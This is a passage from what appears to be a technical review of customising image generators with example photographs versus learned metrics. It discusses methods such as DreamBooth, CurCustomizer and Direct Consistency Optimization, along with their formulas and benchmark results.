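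The editor fails where the VLM gives poor feedback. For example, it can't reliably move a mug to the other side of the frame, because VLMs are weak at spatial reasoning. It also changes small details that should stay the same. Kumari tried to correct this by having the editor undo each edit and comparing the result with the original photograph, but the overall score fell to about 5.2.

### One particular dog

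Drifting details matter most when the concept is an individual. On a benchmark of 30 subjects placed in new scenes, Kumari measured the DINOv2 similarity between each generated subject and its photograph, with the backgrounds masked out. The editor scored 0.70 in four steps, while FLUX.1-Kontext scored 0.75 in eight and 0.77 with full sampling. The training used no before-and-after pairs, but the user still has to supply a photograph of the subject every time, because the VLM can check whether two dogs look alike but has no record of the user's dog.

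*CRAFT* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows the same split between training pairs and reference pictures. Earlier systems for placing given subjects in new scenes learned from between 150,000 and over 2 million pairs, each with a reference picture and a finished scene. CRAFT needs no finished scenes and trains on 10,000 samples of generated reference pictures, with masks that mark the subject.

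One of its metrics scores the generator's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to each part of the output. If a_i is the attention that patch i of the reference picture receives, and m_i is 1 on the subject and 0 on the background, the metric is

r = Σ a_i · m_i / Σ a_i

If three patches receive 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and only the first two lie on the subject, r is 0.75. Raising r makes the generator take details from the dog rather than the lawn behind it. Another metric compares the generated subject, located using the attention, with the reference. This approach requires a generator that already accepts reference pictures, and the user still has to provide a picture.

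If the generator accepts only text, the examples have to go into its weights. Zhou, Wang and colleagues, in *Customized Text-to-Image Generation with Curriculum Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, do this in two stages. Their method, CurCustomizer, first fine-tunes the generator on three to six pictures of the subject, much as DreamBooth does. It then raises six metrics by reinforcement learning: the match to the prompt (CLIP-T), two measures of similarity to the subject (CLIP-I and DINO), the LAION predictor, PickScore and ImageReward. Both subject metrics have the form

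r(x) = cos(E(x), E(x_ref))

where E is the CLIP or DINO image encoder and x_ref is one of the user's pictures. Without those pictures the formula has nothing to compare x with.

The metrics pull against each other. As ordinary fine-tuning on the pictures proceeds, similarity to the subject tends to rise at the expense of the match to the prompt. When Zhou and colleagues scaled the six metrics to the same range and maximised their sum, the reverse happened: prompt match and PickScore rose, and CLIP-I fell. CurCustomizer therefore changes the weights during training. Let z be a metric's current value minus its recent average, divided by its usual fluctuation. The weight w minimises

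w · z + β · (ln w)²

where β here controls how strongly the weights respond. With β = 1, a metric at its recent average gets a weight of 1. One that is a full unit above it gets 0.70, and one a full unit below gets 2.72, the largest weight allowed. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1, so the metrics that are falling behind get most of the training signal.

The table shows results for 30 subjects with 25 prompts each. For the last column, 30 people ranked the pictures from six methods, with 1 as the best rank.

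| Method | CLIP-T | CLIP-I | DINO | PickScore | Average human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | 0.273 | 0.771 | 0.567 | 20.69 | 5.84 |
| DreamBooth | 0.288 | 0.790 | 0.632 | 20.28 | 3.14 |
| DPG | 0.291 | 0.797 | 0.641 | 21.03 | 2.80 |
| CurCustomizer | 0.316 | 0.803 | 0.661 | 21.94 | 2.04 |

CurCustomizer was trained on all four metrics in the table, so the human ranking is better evidence than its lead on them. Compared with DreamBooth, CurCustomizer scored 9.5% higher on prompt match and 1.6% and 4.5% higher on the two subject metrics. The scales differ, but the pattern suggests that the model had already learned most of the dog's identity from the pictures in the first stage, and that training on the metrics mainly restored its ability to follow prompts. All six metrics are neural networks with gradients, and Clark and colleagues had already backpropagated through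 PickScore and the LAION predictor. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless chose reinforcement learning on the ground that metrics of image quality, especially human preference, are not differentiable.

DPG, from *Powerful and Flexible* (2024), uses a differentiable reward. In the paper's own user study, people judged DPG's pictures more faithful to the subject than DreamBooth's in 55% of answers and less faithful in 12%, with almost no difference in how well the two followed the prompt. A metric can therefore improve fidelity to the subject with the same few photographs.

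How well a similarity metric works depends on how closely its score matches what people mean by "the same dog". *From Competition to Synergy* (2025) compared several metrics with human judgements of identity and found correlations of 0.37 for CLIP-I, 0.42 for DINO, 0.49 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (the best of three VLMs) and 0.60 for DINO-Seg, which presumably compares only the subject, without the background. Comparing whole pictures also rewards copying the reference picture's background. For scenes with several subjects, *PSR* (2025) avoids this by cropping each subject from the output and from its reference picture before comparing their DINO features.

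It is also possible to leave the similarity score unwritten. Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Consistency Optimization for Robust Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue that a good one is hard to obtain from a few pictures. Their method adds noise to a reference picture and compares the squared error of the customised network's noise prediction, e_new, with that of the base network, e_base. The loss is

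−ln σ(β_t · (e_base − e_new))

where β_t sets the strength at each noise level. Its gradient is the ordinary denoising gradient multiplied by a factor proportional to 1 − σ(β_t · (e_base − e_new)). This factor starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.05 once the expression in the inner brackets, times β_t, reaches 3, so training eases off as the model moves away from the base. The result kept both the subject and the prompt better than DreamBooth did.

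The paper shows that this loss maximises an implicit metric under a KL penalty. The formula for the tilted distribution can be solved for the score, so any customised model that stays within the base model's range corresponds to some metric, including a model trained only on photographs. Examples and metrics can therefore specify the same concepts in principle, but to use a metric, the user must be able to write it down or find a network that computes it.

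### Which concepts suit a metric

Examples always show incidental features as well as the concept. Suppose that a hundred such features each appear in half of all photographs, independently of one another. In a set of five photographs, each feature has a 1 in 16 chance, or 2 × (1/2)⁵, of being present in all of them or absent from all of them, so about six of the hundred will look like part of the concept. In a set of ten, the expected number falls to about 0.2. *Subject-driven Text-to-Image Generation via Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that when every reference picture of a bowl contained blueberries, the customised model went wrong on an ambiguous prompt. A metric can also reward unwanted features, but these don't depend on which pictures the user took.

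Absence is a concept of this kind. Five photographs of empty markets would probably teach a model to draw empty markets, along with the stalls and weather in those five, but would teach it little about empty railway stations. A detector's score for "person" applies to both. Kumari's editor offers some evidence for using a metric here. It did badly at removing objects when it was trained only to match the original generator's pictures, even though the captions described the scene without those objects. Asking the VLM whether the object was still there fixed much of this. Absence can also be taught without a metric. An earlier chapter of the thesis removes a concept, such as an artist's style, by training the model to draw a broader category in its place.

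Extremes suit a metric for a different reason. Thorkelsdottir and Banerjee (2026), in *Gradual Fine-Tuning for Flow Matching Models*, work out where training on examples leads. With a penalty of strength β for leaving the base model, the best velocity is

v_new = v_target/(1 + β) + β · v_base/(1 + β)

where v_target is the velocity that generates the distribution the examples came from. At β = 1 the customised model uses the average of the two velocities, and as β shrinks to zero it reaches the examples' distribution and stops. If the examples have an average brightness of 0.7, so will the outputs. A brightness metric keeps pushing past 0.7. That is a drawback for brightness and an advantage for a protein's stability or a bicycle frame's weight.

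People often want to use examples alone. Someone with thousands of suitable samples does not need to define a reward, as Thorkelsdottir and Banerjee point out, and avoids the instability and gaming that they associate with learned rewards. The samples also capture requirements that nobody thought to write down, such as the correct number of fingers.

Examples are better for identity, and for any concept that existing networks don't recognise. A plant disease that first appeared last month has no detector, and a VLM may misclassify it as an older disease. Training a classifier to use as the metric requires labelled pictures of the disease and of similar conditions, usually far more than the three to five pictures that DreamBooth needs. Users also need a few examples to test whether an existing network recognises the concept, by checking that it scores real cases above near misses.

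### The data inside a learned metric

Most of the metrics in use still depend on a dataset that someone else collected, such as the captioned images used to train CLIP or the judgements used to train a preference model. This is one objection to replacing reference datasets with metrics. It doesn't apply to a formula such as average brightness or JPEG error, and it applies only partly to a surrogate trained on data from a simulator.

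The usual reply is that one metric serves many customisations. *Dual-Process Image Generation*, for example, used one off-the-shelf VLM for four kinds of visual control without retraining it. If a metric was trained on half a million judgements and a thousand people each use it for one concept, that is 500 judgements per concept, and fewer as more people use it. Each concept still needs its own LoRA, so sharing a metric reduces the data needed per concept but not the number of training runs.

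This reply deals with the cost of the data but not its content. A metric has the same blind spots each time it is used, and can pass them to every model customised with it.

The objection also applies to customisation by examples. DreamBooth can learn a particular dog from a few photographs because its base model was trained on images of many dogs. Both methods rely on data that the user never sees. For the user, it matters whether that data covered the concept, as it did for watercolour and empty streets but not for the user's own dog.

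Where the data did cover the concept, a metric has another advantage over a large set of synthetic pairs: it is easier to replace. Park and colleagues note that such pairs tie a method to the generator that made them and become outdated when a better generator appears. Kumari's editor improved with a larger VLM, on the same photographs and instructions.
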